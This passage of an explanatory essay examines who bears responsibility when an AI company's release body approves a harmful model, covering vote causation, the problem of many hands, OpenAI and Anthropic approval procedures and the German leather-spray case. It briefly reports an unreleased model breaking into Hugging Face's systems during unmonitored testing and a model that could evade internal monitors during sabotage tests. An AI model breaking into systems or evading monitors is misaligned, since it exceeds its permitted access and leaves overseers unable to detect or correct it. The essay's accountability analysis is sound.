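# Who is responsible when an AI company's release committee approves a harmful model?

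## Why is it hard to blame anyone for a committee's decision?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, use groups of people to decide whether to deploy a new model. A release body is a person or group that must approve a model before the company deploys it, or a group that only advises on the decision. Groups also decide whether to roll back a released model, which means withdrawing it, replacing it with an earlier version or restricting access to it. When a released model does serious harm, the injured, the public and perhaps a prosecutor will want to know who allowed its release. Each member of the group may be able to say truthfully that the model would have been released even without them.

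The defence is older than AI and harder to answer than it looks. German courts faced it in a case about a leather spray that made its users ill, and almost anyone who sits on a board or a city council can raise it.

### Six votes to one

Suppose a release committee has seven members and needs at least four votes to approve a model. Before voting, the members receive a report on biological misuse, meaning the use of the model to help make or spread something like a pathogen or a toxin. The report assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the model's safeguards in place, and describes those safeguards as "probably adequate". Six members vote to approve, one votes against, and the company releases the model. Later someone gets past the safeguards, and people are harmed as a result.

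Real procedures at the companies are messier than this. To keep the example clean, suppose that the harm could not have happened without this model, so that the release as a whole plainly made a difference. Suppose too that the members voted at the same moment and that no vote swayed another. (In a real meeting, a member who spoke up might have brought two colleagues along, and then the arithmetic would change.)

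Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a result only if the result would not have happened without it. If any one of the six members who approved the model had voted against it, the committee would still have approved it 5–2, the company would have released it, and the same harm would have followed. So none of the six approving votes is a but-for cause of the harm.

An approving vote passes the test only when the number of approvals exactly equals the number required. Such a vote is pivotal, meaning that changing it would have changed the decision. At 4–3, all four approving votes are pivotal, so all four members are causes of the release. If a fifth member also approves, the count is 5–2 and no vote is pivotal. Oddly, the number of causes drops from four to zero even though one more person has approved and nobody has done any less. By this test, a member of a 4–3 majority could escape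 blame by persuading a colleague to approve.

This situation is called overdetermination, which means that more acts contributed to a result than were needed, so removing any one of them would not change it. Six members voted for a release that required four votes. Together they could have stopped it, and so could any three of them, since three changed votes turn 6–1 into 3–4, but none of them could have stopped it alone.

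Courts rely on the same test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a man who had sold heroin to a user who then died with several drugs in his body. Federal law set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say whether the user would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough. Justice Scalia compared the case to a baseball game in which the visiting team's first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, nobody would say that. A committee's 6–1 approval looks much like the 5–2 game, because a majority would remain if any one member switched sides.

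The justices knew of exceptions to the but-for test. If one attacker stabs a victim fatally while another, acting independently, shoots the same victim in the head, courts will generally hold the stabber liable for homicide, though the victim would have died anyway. The committee member is in a stranger position than the stabber, whose wound was enough to kill. The member's vote was not necessary for the release, and it was not sufficient either, because the rule requires four votes. The Court also quoted a broader rule from a leading treatise on tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Under that rule, if several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause, and the test applied to each alone would absolve them all, each person's conduct counts as a cause. This fits the committee almost exactly, but according to the treatise, no judicial opinion had approved the rule as of 1984.

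In *Burrage*, the justices were interpreting two words in one criminal statute, and they resolved doubts in the defendant's favour, as American courts do with criminal statutes. Courts can be more relaxed outside criminal law. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether insurers owed money to businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses from cases of disease within a set distance, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued, in effect, that the government would have ordered the closures even if nobody nearby had fallen ill. The judges disagreed and held that every case in the country by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure, although no single case was necessary or sufficient. The 6–1 vote has the same structure, and the court's answer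 is the opposite of the one the baseball example suggests. But the judges were interpreting insurance contracts, so their ruling cannot simply be applied to whether a person deserves punishment.

### The problem of many hands

The puzzle about votes is part of a wider difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging officials personally, by what they caused and by how freely and knowingly they acted. Writers on engineering and computing later took up the problem. Cooper, Laufer and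 colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, extended it from ordinary software to machine learning, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, say the problem is worse with AI.

In most such cases, blame is hard to assign partly because it is hard to find out who did what. An oil spill or a bank failure has a long history, and people who may have left years ago contributed to it in different ways. The seven-member committee's decision has no such history. The minutes would show how everyone voted, and the six did exactly the same thing. Blame is still hard to assign, so better records alone will not solve the problem.

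*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Officials use it more than private people do because it is more often true in an organisation, where someone else would have signed. The objection is that if one of six approving members can escape blame by pointing to the other five, each of those five can do the same, and nobody is responsible.

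This shows that the excuse has a consequence most people will dislike, but not that the excuse is false. Someone could accept that no individual member is responsible and say that the company is. Thompson accepts sanctions against organisations but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because doing so makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. In the example, the member who voted against would be treated the same as the other six. A fine on the company also ends up falling on people, who may not be the ones who voted. Yet Thompson grants that blaming individuals has limits too. After a large disaster, everyone's mistakes can add up to much less than the harm.

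For overdetermined results, Thompson would loosen the but-for test, following the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. An act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. This handles the stabbing and the gunshot, because without the gunshot the knife becomes necessary. With votes it is less clear what to imagine away, because no other single vote was sufficient. Removing all five of the other approvals leaves a vote that achieves nothing, while removing exactly two makes the remaining vote pivotal. A defender of the loosened test has to give a reason for removing exactly two, other than wanting to hold the member responsible.

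### Four questions about each member

Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which people use to mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role and causality as notions that sometimes overlap with moral responsibility. For a release committee, it helps to ask separately whether a member contributed to the harm, was at fault, should answer for it, and can be held legally liable.

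As Porter and colleagues use the term, a person contributes to an outcome if they are one of its causes, even if they are not the only or most important one. Contributing does not by itself make a person blameworthy, but people find it hard to separate causation from blame. NHS England, which runs the English health service, has advised patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because staff associate it so strongly with blame.

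A person is at fault when their conduct falls short of the standard it ought to meet. Suppose that one of the six approving members read the report closely, asked what justified the word "probably" and got a sensible answer, while another never opened it. Their identical votes made the same contribution, whatever that was, but the two members were not equally at fault. On the definition that Cooper and colleagues take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, blame for a harm requires both causation and fault. The vote count matters so much because, if no approving vote was a cause of the injuries, even the member who never opened the report is not to blame for them.

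That member might still be to blame for something else. Thompson advises describing outcomes narrowly, for example as the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling a well rather than as the environmental damage from the spill. Not reading the report was the member's own doing, however the others voted. But failing to read a report is a much lesser charge than helping to injure people, and the injured may reasonably feel that it misses the point.

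The kind of accountability that matters for a release body is a relation between an actor and a forum, as Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible. Openness alone is not enough, because a company could publish the report and how each member voted, and the members would still be unaccountable if they had no obligation to explain themselves to anyone.

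A person can be accountable in this sense without having caused anything. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may designate people as accountable because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened or their deep pockets. The member who voted against approval could properly have to appear before an inquiry and describe the meeting. (Usage varies, and this causes trouble. Porter and colleagues reserve "moral accountability" for people who deserve resentment or punishment, and on their account one has to have been a cause to deserve that.)

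A person is liable if a court can punish them or order them to pay compensation. A crime generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Porter and colleagues list four elements of negligence, the main civil wrong in common-law countries such as England and the United States: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm was of a kind that the duty covered. A committee member could use the puzzle about the votes as a defence by disputing the third element, causation.

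Legal liability does not always depend on contribution or fault. An employer can be liable for wrongs its employees commit, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some offences require no harmful result: the heroin seller in *Burrage* remained guilty of selling heroin, whatever had killed the buyer. Sometimes liability falls on the person closest to the harm. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge the company, despite what Porter and colleagues describe as well-documented engineering failures. Members of a release committee are much further removed from the injury than a driver is.

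### Responsibility for a past harm and for a future task

"The head of biosecurity is responsible for biological risk" describes a job when the person is appointed, but sounds like a finding of fault after people have been harmed. Porter and colleagues call the job role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that go with a position. They treat it as forward-looking, whereas liability concerns something that has already happened.

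Responsibility for a task does not depend on the vote count. All seven members can have a duty to read the report before voting, and each of them either reads it or does not. Neglecting that duty can later count as a fault. But a member is not to blame for the harm just because they had the duty. Porter and colleagues insist that having had the duty is only one condition of liability or blame, and that the others must also hold.

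Thompson uses forward-looking responsibility to address the problem of many hands. An organisation should name particular people to watch over its structure and correct its defects, so that if they fail, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. This approach still requires looking back at what individuals did, and Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to do so. Its ten members, drawn from both American parties, set out to give a full account and identify lessons, but not to assign individual blame. One of the chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. That may well have been the right political choice, but Thompson objects that an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next people who have to decide. If the company in the example rewrote its approval procedure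 after the harm but never asked what the six had read before they voted, their successors would learn little about how to use their own votes beyond the new procedure.

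## Who approves and withdraws models at the leading AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their procedures for approving a model, and neither procedure involves a vote, so the example of a committee of seven was a simplification that misled in this respect. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a group gives advice and one person decides. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two people decide together. Probably only directors and trustees vote, and they usually hear about a decision rather than make it. So fewer people can say "I would have been outvoted" than the example suggested, though several others can say something close to it.

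### OpenAI: a group advises and one person decides

The main source is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself) and write up the results. If the model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds, they also write a report that describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Then "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release the model and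 accepts any remaining risk.

OpenAI's advisers have little independence. The CEO or the CEO's delegate appoints them for one-year terms and also picks the chair. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so a recommendation may not reflect what most members think. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which means the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

The group itself approves the accounts of how each kind of harm might come about, and staff use these to set the thresholds. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. If the group ruled that a model fell outside the framework, the model would not go through the procedure at all, so an adviser could do more to bring about a harmful release through such a ruling than by joining in a recommendation.

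The board of directors is above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". But the board does not have to approve anything, so a release stands unless the board reverses it.

All this comes from the April 2025 version of the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger level in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may change who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers to the same appendix on decision-making. The document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with those requirements and gives the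 Irish company's directors oversight of risk for EU purposes, but it names no individual when assigning these responsibilities.

### Anthropic: two people decide together

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the final decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy. Anthropic's experts first write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment. After the internal review, the CEO and the officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects directors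 to the board.

The policy seems to require both the CEO and the officer to approve a release, so either can block it. But it has no rule for what happens if they disagree, or for who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the CEO can replace a reluctant officer, requiring the officer's approval is a weaker check than it appears.

It can also be hard to match an approval to a model. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, though it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. Someone asking who approved a particular model might therefore find the officer's approval of that release and a general report that the CEO approved months earlier.

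The policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report, though still not each release, when marginal-risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

The argument is the excuse Thompson examined, applied to a company, and it faces the same objection, since each rival can make the same argument about Anthropic. Requiring the board and the Trust to approve does not remove the objection, but it prevents two executives from relying on the argument by themselves.

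OpenAI's framework allows similar reasoning. The company may adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework requires no additional approval for such a change.

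Anthropic's two deciders also have more discretion than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since the policy was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic has had to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. When the deciders weigh benefits against risks, they have to defend their own judgment rather than point to a fixed rule.

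### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves releases, while the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to "the appropriate governance function". Neither term specifies who decides or whether they vote. Meta, in its *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025, left the decision to a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI, in a risk policy of the same year, planned to give each major risk an owner responsible for reducing it. This role-responsibility need not include the power to stop a release.

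### Which of these people could have stopped a release?

These arrangements and the imaginary committee fall into four structures. The structures differ in whether one person's refusal would have changed the outcome, which is the but-for test.

| Structure | Nearest example | Whose refusal would have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Directors or trustees, if they decide by majority | Nobody's, if the majority was larger than necessary |
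| Joint approval by two people | Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either person's |
| Advice followed by one decider | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its CEO or delegate | The decider's; an adviser's only if the decider would have listened |
| A superior body that can reverse but stays silent | OpenAI's board | Nobody's refusal is needed; the body would have to act |

The puzzle about votes doesn't arise when the CEO and the officer must both approve a release, because either can block it by refusing, just as any of the four in the majority could have done in the 4–3 vote. The officer might still say that the CEO would have found a more willing officer, but that is a claim about power inside the company and is much harder to check than a vote count.

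When one person decides on the advice of others, that person's decision clearly makes a difference. OpenAI's CEO or delegate could say "my experts told me it was safe", but that bears on whether they were at fault, not on whether their decision caused the harm. It is harder to tell whether the advisers made a difference. Suppose the group recommends release, the CEO agrees, and people are later harmed. Whether a contrary recommendation would have prevented the harm depends on how the CEO would have responded, which cannot be calculated. The advice probably mattered if the CEO had followed the group in each of the last ten cases, but perhaps not if the CEO had overruled it twice that year.

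An individual adviser is one step further from the decision. To show that one adviser's objection would have made a difference, someone would have to show that it would have changed the chair's recommendation, and that the new recommendation would have changed the CEO's decision. A single adviser can therefore offer a version of the no-difference defence even though nobody voted. It is weaker in one way than the committee member's version, because it depends on a guess about how two people would have responded, and that guess might be wrong.

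Real procedures can combine these structures. When marginal-risk analysis plays a major role at Anthropic, the CEO, the officer, the board and the Trust must all approve the Risk Report. Each of the four is necessary, so each passes the but-for test. But if the Trust has five trustees, needs three votes and approves 5–0, no single trustee's vote made a difference, even though the Trust's approval did. The same could be true of the board, in which case requiring approval from both bodies would add two but-for causes without adding any individual who was one.

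OpenAI's board can reverse a release, but it may never do so. If it had nine directors and needed five votes for a reversal, a director who wanted one would have to persuade four others. If none of the nine raised the matter, each could truthfully say that one vote would not have been enough. A director might also say that nobody had told the board there was a problem. OpenAI promises the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can demand more, but the framework does not require the committee to review any particular release.

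### Withdrawing a model

The companies describe how they roll back models in much less detail than how they release them. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. When a severe risk develops quickly, the Safety Advisory Group can handle a report urgently, and its chair should work with Leadership on an immediate response. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, response teams also investigate and, if necessary, act to contain the problem. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks identifies a person who must decide whether a released model stays available, though someone evidently has the authority to withdraw one, since OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

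Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment plans when they approve a Risk Report. Later reports must discuss notable changes in the company's protections. The policy has no separate procedure for withdrawing a model.

Both companies require someone to approve a release, but keeping a model available requires no new approval unless a review prompts one. This matters for blame because an investigator can identify the decision to release a model, but may find no decision to examine if the person who approved it learns of injuries a month later and leaves the model online.

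A release body can also miss harm altogether, because a model can do damage before its release. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework does cover some internal deployments and, for the most dangerous models, development itself. But investigators would most want to trace the decision to run the tests without monitoring, and a record of who approved releases would be little help.

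### What outsiders cannot see

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its testing and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary, subject to limits on sensitive information, but the public has no equivalent right. The framework does not name the group's members or its chair, and it does not require OpenAI to announce when the CEO has delegated a decision. An outsider could therefore read the published reasoning for a release without learning whether the advisers had opposed it.

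This makes it hard for outsiders to judge the position of OpenAI's advisers. Whether their advice made a difference depends partly on how often the CEO follows it, and the company does not have to publish that information.

Anthropic is more open about who decides, because its policy assigns the decision to two identifiable offices. It publishes its Risk Reports in redacted form and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report since April 2026, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Otherwise, an outside review is required only when a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

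The review may still come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. The reviewers examine the company's reasoning, and a separate review checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedure. Neither review has to reveal whether the CEO and the officer disagreed, or what doubts either had.

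OpenAI has also started to let outsiders in. In November 2026, it announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings could show that a safeguard was weak when OpenAI approved a model. To judge the people who approved it, an inquiry would also need to know what each of them had read and what they had said about it.

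There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of a model's weak points could help an attacker, and advisers may speak more frankly if they expect their doubts to stay private. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the advisers' names or from the mere fact that the CEO had overruled them.

### Who made OpenAI's decisions in 2026?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both accounts. Nobody disputes that senior staff within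 existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation and the CEO or a delegate made the decision, and the reorganisation did not by itself change either role. The Next Web therefore overstates the power of the previous team when it says that a named team "owned that call" and that regulators and reporters could point to it afterwards. The reorganisation may, however, have changed the evidence that the group and the CEO receive. If three people each assess one kind of risk, each can say that someone else was responsible for assessing the overall risk. On the other hand, a leader with a single subject is easier to question about it than a whole team is, and all three have the same boss. Specialists who work beside the engineers may also notice problems that a separate team would miss.

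The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how little the public learns about even major decisions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its framework. OpenAI paused some training and research, but The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made that decision.

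OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after concluding that it did meet the Critical threshold and strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. It also reported that the model was better aligned and harder to misuse than its predecessor. Under the framework, the CEO or a delegate should have been the one to weigh those findings and accept the remaining risk, but the overview uses "we" throughout and names nobody.

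On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The public therefore knows who explained the decision, which is more than OpenAI disclosed about the August slowdown, but not who made it. Jain may have decided as the CEO's delegate, persuaded the CEO, or only given the reasons for a decision that others had reached. A refusal is especially hard to trace because a release needs approval from the CEO or the CEO's delegate, while a model can stall much earlier if the safety staff decline to put it forward.

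Anthropic's most recent decision to hold back is easier to connect with a person. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It is less clear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had to agree, because the policy's approval procedure is written for decisions to go ahead, and Anthropic has said it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.

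## How have criminal courts answered "my vote made no difference"?

The best-known criminal case about this defence concerns a decision to keep a product on sale, the kind of decision for which AI companies describe their procedures least. In May 1981 the managing directors of a German company agreed not to recall a leather spray that seemed to be making its users ill. None of them could have ordered a recall alone, but on 6 July 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, known as the BGH, upheld criminal convictions against four managers. Hardly any German scholar thinks this defence should have succeeded, but scholars have disagreed ever since about why it fails. English and American courts start from different rules, some of which would help the six members who approved the model.

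### The leather-spray case

According to the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the company made shoe and leather-care products and sold its sprays through two subsidiaries. From late autumn 1980, customers reported coughing, trouble breathing and fever after using the sprays, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Many went to hospital, some into intensive care, though most soon recovered.

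The company's staff found no manufacturing fault in the cans that customers returned. One spray had contained more silicone oil since mid-1980, so the company reversed that change and later removed the oil entirely. It also went back to an earlier supplier of resins. The reports kept coming, now about both brands. In mid-April 1981 the company stopped making and selling certain sprays, but it resumed after a few days because its own chemists had found nothing.

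On 12 May all four managing directors of the parent company held a special meeting solely to discuss the injuries. The head of the central laboratory told them that the tests so far gave no sign of toxicity and therefore no reason for a recall. He proposed further tests by an outside institute and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall, a halt to sales or a public warning only if the tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of the two subsidiaries heard about the decision afterwards and adopted it for their own companies.

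More people fell ill. The company began a recall only in September 1983, after the federal health office and the health ministry had intervened. Nobody ever identified the harmful substance.

The trial court in Mainz convicted the managers of negligently causing bodily harm for up to four injuries each before the meeting, and of dangerous bodily harm, an intentional offence, for 38 injuries after it. The managers did not want to hurt anyone, but under German law a person can act intentionally by recognising harm as a real possibility and accepting it. Two directors of the parent company received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months and fines. The head of one subsidiary received a suspended one-year sentence and a fine, and the head of the other received only a fine. Of the other two directors, one had died and the court had separated the case against the other. The trial court also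 convicted the head of the laboratory of aiding the offence by informing and advising the directors badly, but the BGH acquitted him.

Ten of the 38 later injuries came from sprays that the companies made or distributed after the meeting, so the managers were liable for something they had done. In the other 28 cases, and in all four earlier ones, the cans had already reached the shops. The charge in those cases was failing to act, which is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to act. The BGH held that the managers had this duty because they had created a danger by marketing the sprays. They had to avert that danger, if necessary by a recall, even if they had not been careless when they first sold the sprays.

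The managers argued that nobody knew which substance was to blame, that the authorities still thought milder measures sufficient, and that a recall would cost money and damage the companies' reputation. The judges rejected all three arguments. The trial court had ruled out every explanation other than the sprays, and that was enough even though the harmful substance had not been identified. A prosecutor who could trace an injury to an AI model might likewise not have to explain what went wrong inside it. The sprays brought in only 6–8% of the parent company's turnover, and customers' health came first. The judges left open what should happen if customers faced only minor harm and a recall might ruin the company.

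The directors also could not excuse themselves by saying they ran separate departments, which were chemistry, technology and purchasing, administration, and sales. The judges held that all of them had to act in a crisis that affected the whole company. OpenAI's research leaders, who each cover one kind of risk, are not company directors, but a court might reject the same defense if they used it after a disaster.

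### How the BGH dealt with the votes

The trial judges had assumed that each manager could have ordered a recall. The BGH corrected this. The directors decided by majority, so each was obliged only to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a joint decision to recall. None of them had tried. But anyone who had tried might have failed against the resistance of the others, and under the but-for test that possibility would clear each of them in turn. (One director had a little more power than this suggests. If the others outvoted him, they had to suspend the decision, and the chair of the supervisory board then had the final say.)

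For the injuries after the meeting, the judges relied on co-perpetration, the doctrine that makes each participant in a joint plan responsible for what the others do under it. The directors had a duty they could fulfil only together, and on 12 May they jointly decided not to. Each was therefore responsible for the inaction of all of them, which prevented a recall. The heads of the subsidiaries joined the plan when they endorsed it, since the later injuries had not yet happened.

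For the four earlier injuries, which came before any joint decision, the judges addressed causation directly. If several people bring about a result only through their combined contributions, each contribution is a cause, and the judges thought the same must be true of failures to act. A director could not escape responsibility by saying that the others would have outvoted him.

That principle fits the directors less well than it fits four people who each add a quarter of a lethal dose, because a recall would have failed even if only two or three of the directors had done nothing. The judges also argued, more practically, that if the defence worked, every director could escape by pointing to the equally wrongful inaction of the others. They wrote that this obviously could not be right. Their argument is much the same as Thompson's objection to the excuse, and neither explains how an unnecessary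 vote causes anything.

The BGH later ruled on the case of members of East Germany's Politburo, who had failed to stop the killing of people fleeing the country. Although the crime was intentional, the judges relied on each member's own omission and found it unnecessary to treat the members as co-perpetrators. *Die Kausalität bei Gremienbeschlüssen* (Narjes, 2019), a law student's survey of the dispute, concludes that the court has been inconsistent.

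### Does a joint plan make up for missing causation?

Puppe (2004), in *Wider die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft*, objects that the BGH used co-perpetration to show that each director helped to cause the result, although co-perpetration already requires this. On the usual German view, which she defends, co-perpetrators must follow an agreed plan to commit an intentional crime, and each must help to cause the result by taking part. She also complains that the judges gave no reason for treating the directors as co-perpetrators, which is a little unfair, since they did point to the joint decision of 12 May.

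Renzikowski (2021), in *Die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft*, thinks the doctrine of joint perpetration exists to hold people responsible for crimes they did not carry out themselves. Partners who agree on a plan put themselves at each other's service, much as if they had signed a contract, so each must answer for what the others do. Nobody then has to prove that each contribution made a difference.

He also accuses Puppe of contradicting herself, because she accepts an exception elsewhere. Suppose two people agree to kill someone but cannot know which drink the victim will choose. One poisons the wine, the other poisons the water, and the victim drinks the water. Under the exception, the one who poisoned the wine is also guilty of the killing, though the wine harmed nobody.

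Even if Renzikowski is right, people who vote the same way may not have a joint plan. Some scholars treat a vote in a secret ballot as both an offer to the other members to vote alike and an acceptance of their offers. Puppe answers that this is only a shared wish, and she tests the idea on a real case. A man had violently tormented his family for years. His stepdaughter hit him over the head with a frying pan and ran to call the police. His wife then found him on the floor and hit him twice more, and nobody could tell whose blows had killed him. Puppe argues that if the women had all wished him dead and known this about one another, treating that as a joint plan would make the wife guilty of the killing even if doctors could prove that her blows were harmless.

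The objection is weak when applied to directors who met in one room and agreed on what to do. It is stronger when applied to the committee in the simplified example, whose seven members vote simultaneously and without influencing one another. Members of a real release committee who discuss a report for an hour and then settle on an answer are much more like the directors.

### Can people be careless together?

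A release committee that misjudges its safeguards is probably careless at worst, so it matters whether co-perpetration extends to negligence. The standard example is a Swiss case from 1987. Two men stood above a river where they knew people often fished. One of them, who could not see the bank, called down to ask whether anyone was there, and nobody answered. He then rolled a stone of more than 100 kilograms down the slope, and his companion rolled one of about 52 kilograms. One of the stones killed a fisherman, but nobody could establish which. The Swiss Federal Court held both men responsible because what they did together had caused the death.

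A German court in Schleswig had reached the opposite result in 1981. Two burglars had used matches to light their way around a dark factory, throwing them away still burning, and the factory burned down. The judges acquitted both men of negligent arson because nobody could tell whose match had started the fire. Renzikowski acknowledges that even the Swiss court later rejected joint negligence in passing.

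Puppe's slogan is that everyone fails alone. Private law can sensibly make both burglars pay, because somebody has to bear a loss that has already happened. But punishment inflicts a new harm, which she thinks only a person's own wrongdoing can justify. She also doubts that anyone can say where a joint project ends. The doctors in a hospital could be described as jointly anaesthetising a patient, operating on the patient, curing the patient or running a hospital, and broader descriptions make more people answerable for one doctor's mistake.

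Renzikowski replies that the partners must be equals, their plan must settle what each of them will do, the project itself must create a risk that the law forbids, and each partner must have been able to foresee the harm. These conditions answer much of the worry about the hospital, because running a hospital does not create a forbidden risk, while rolling boulders down a slope without being able to see the bottom does. Releasing a model with inadequate safeguards might also create one, depending on the standard the law sets for a release.

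The cases of the stones and the matches differ from committee votes, however. One stone hit the fisherman and the other missed, but the evidence could not show which one hit. After a 6–1 vote, no further evidence could reveal which four of the six approvals really approved the model, because there is no such fact. Puppe therefore thinks that committees are a bad reason for introducing joint negligence. In her view, a better account of causation can deal with votes, and the doctrine would make its practical difference in cases like that of the stones, where it would convict people who may have caused nothing.

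### Can each vote be a cause by itself?

Narjes compares several theories meant to provide that account, using the example of a five-member committee that decides by majority. A, B, C and D vote for a harmful proposal and E votes against it.

Some scholars say that the result to be explained is the exact decision. Without A's vote the decision would have been 3–2, so A's vote was necessary for the committee's 4–1 decision. But E's vote was necessary for that decision too, and it would be perverse to blame E for a proposal that E opposed. Besides, the crime consists in the injury, which would have been the same after a 3–2 vote.

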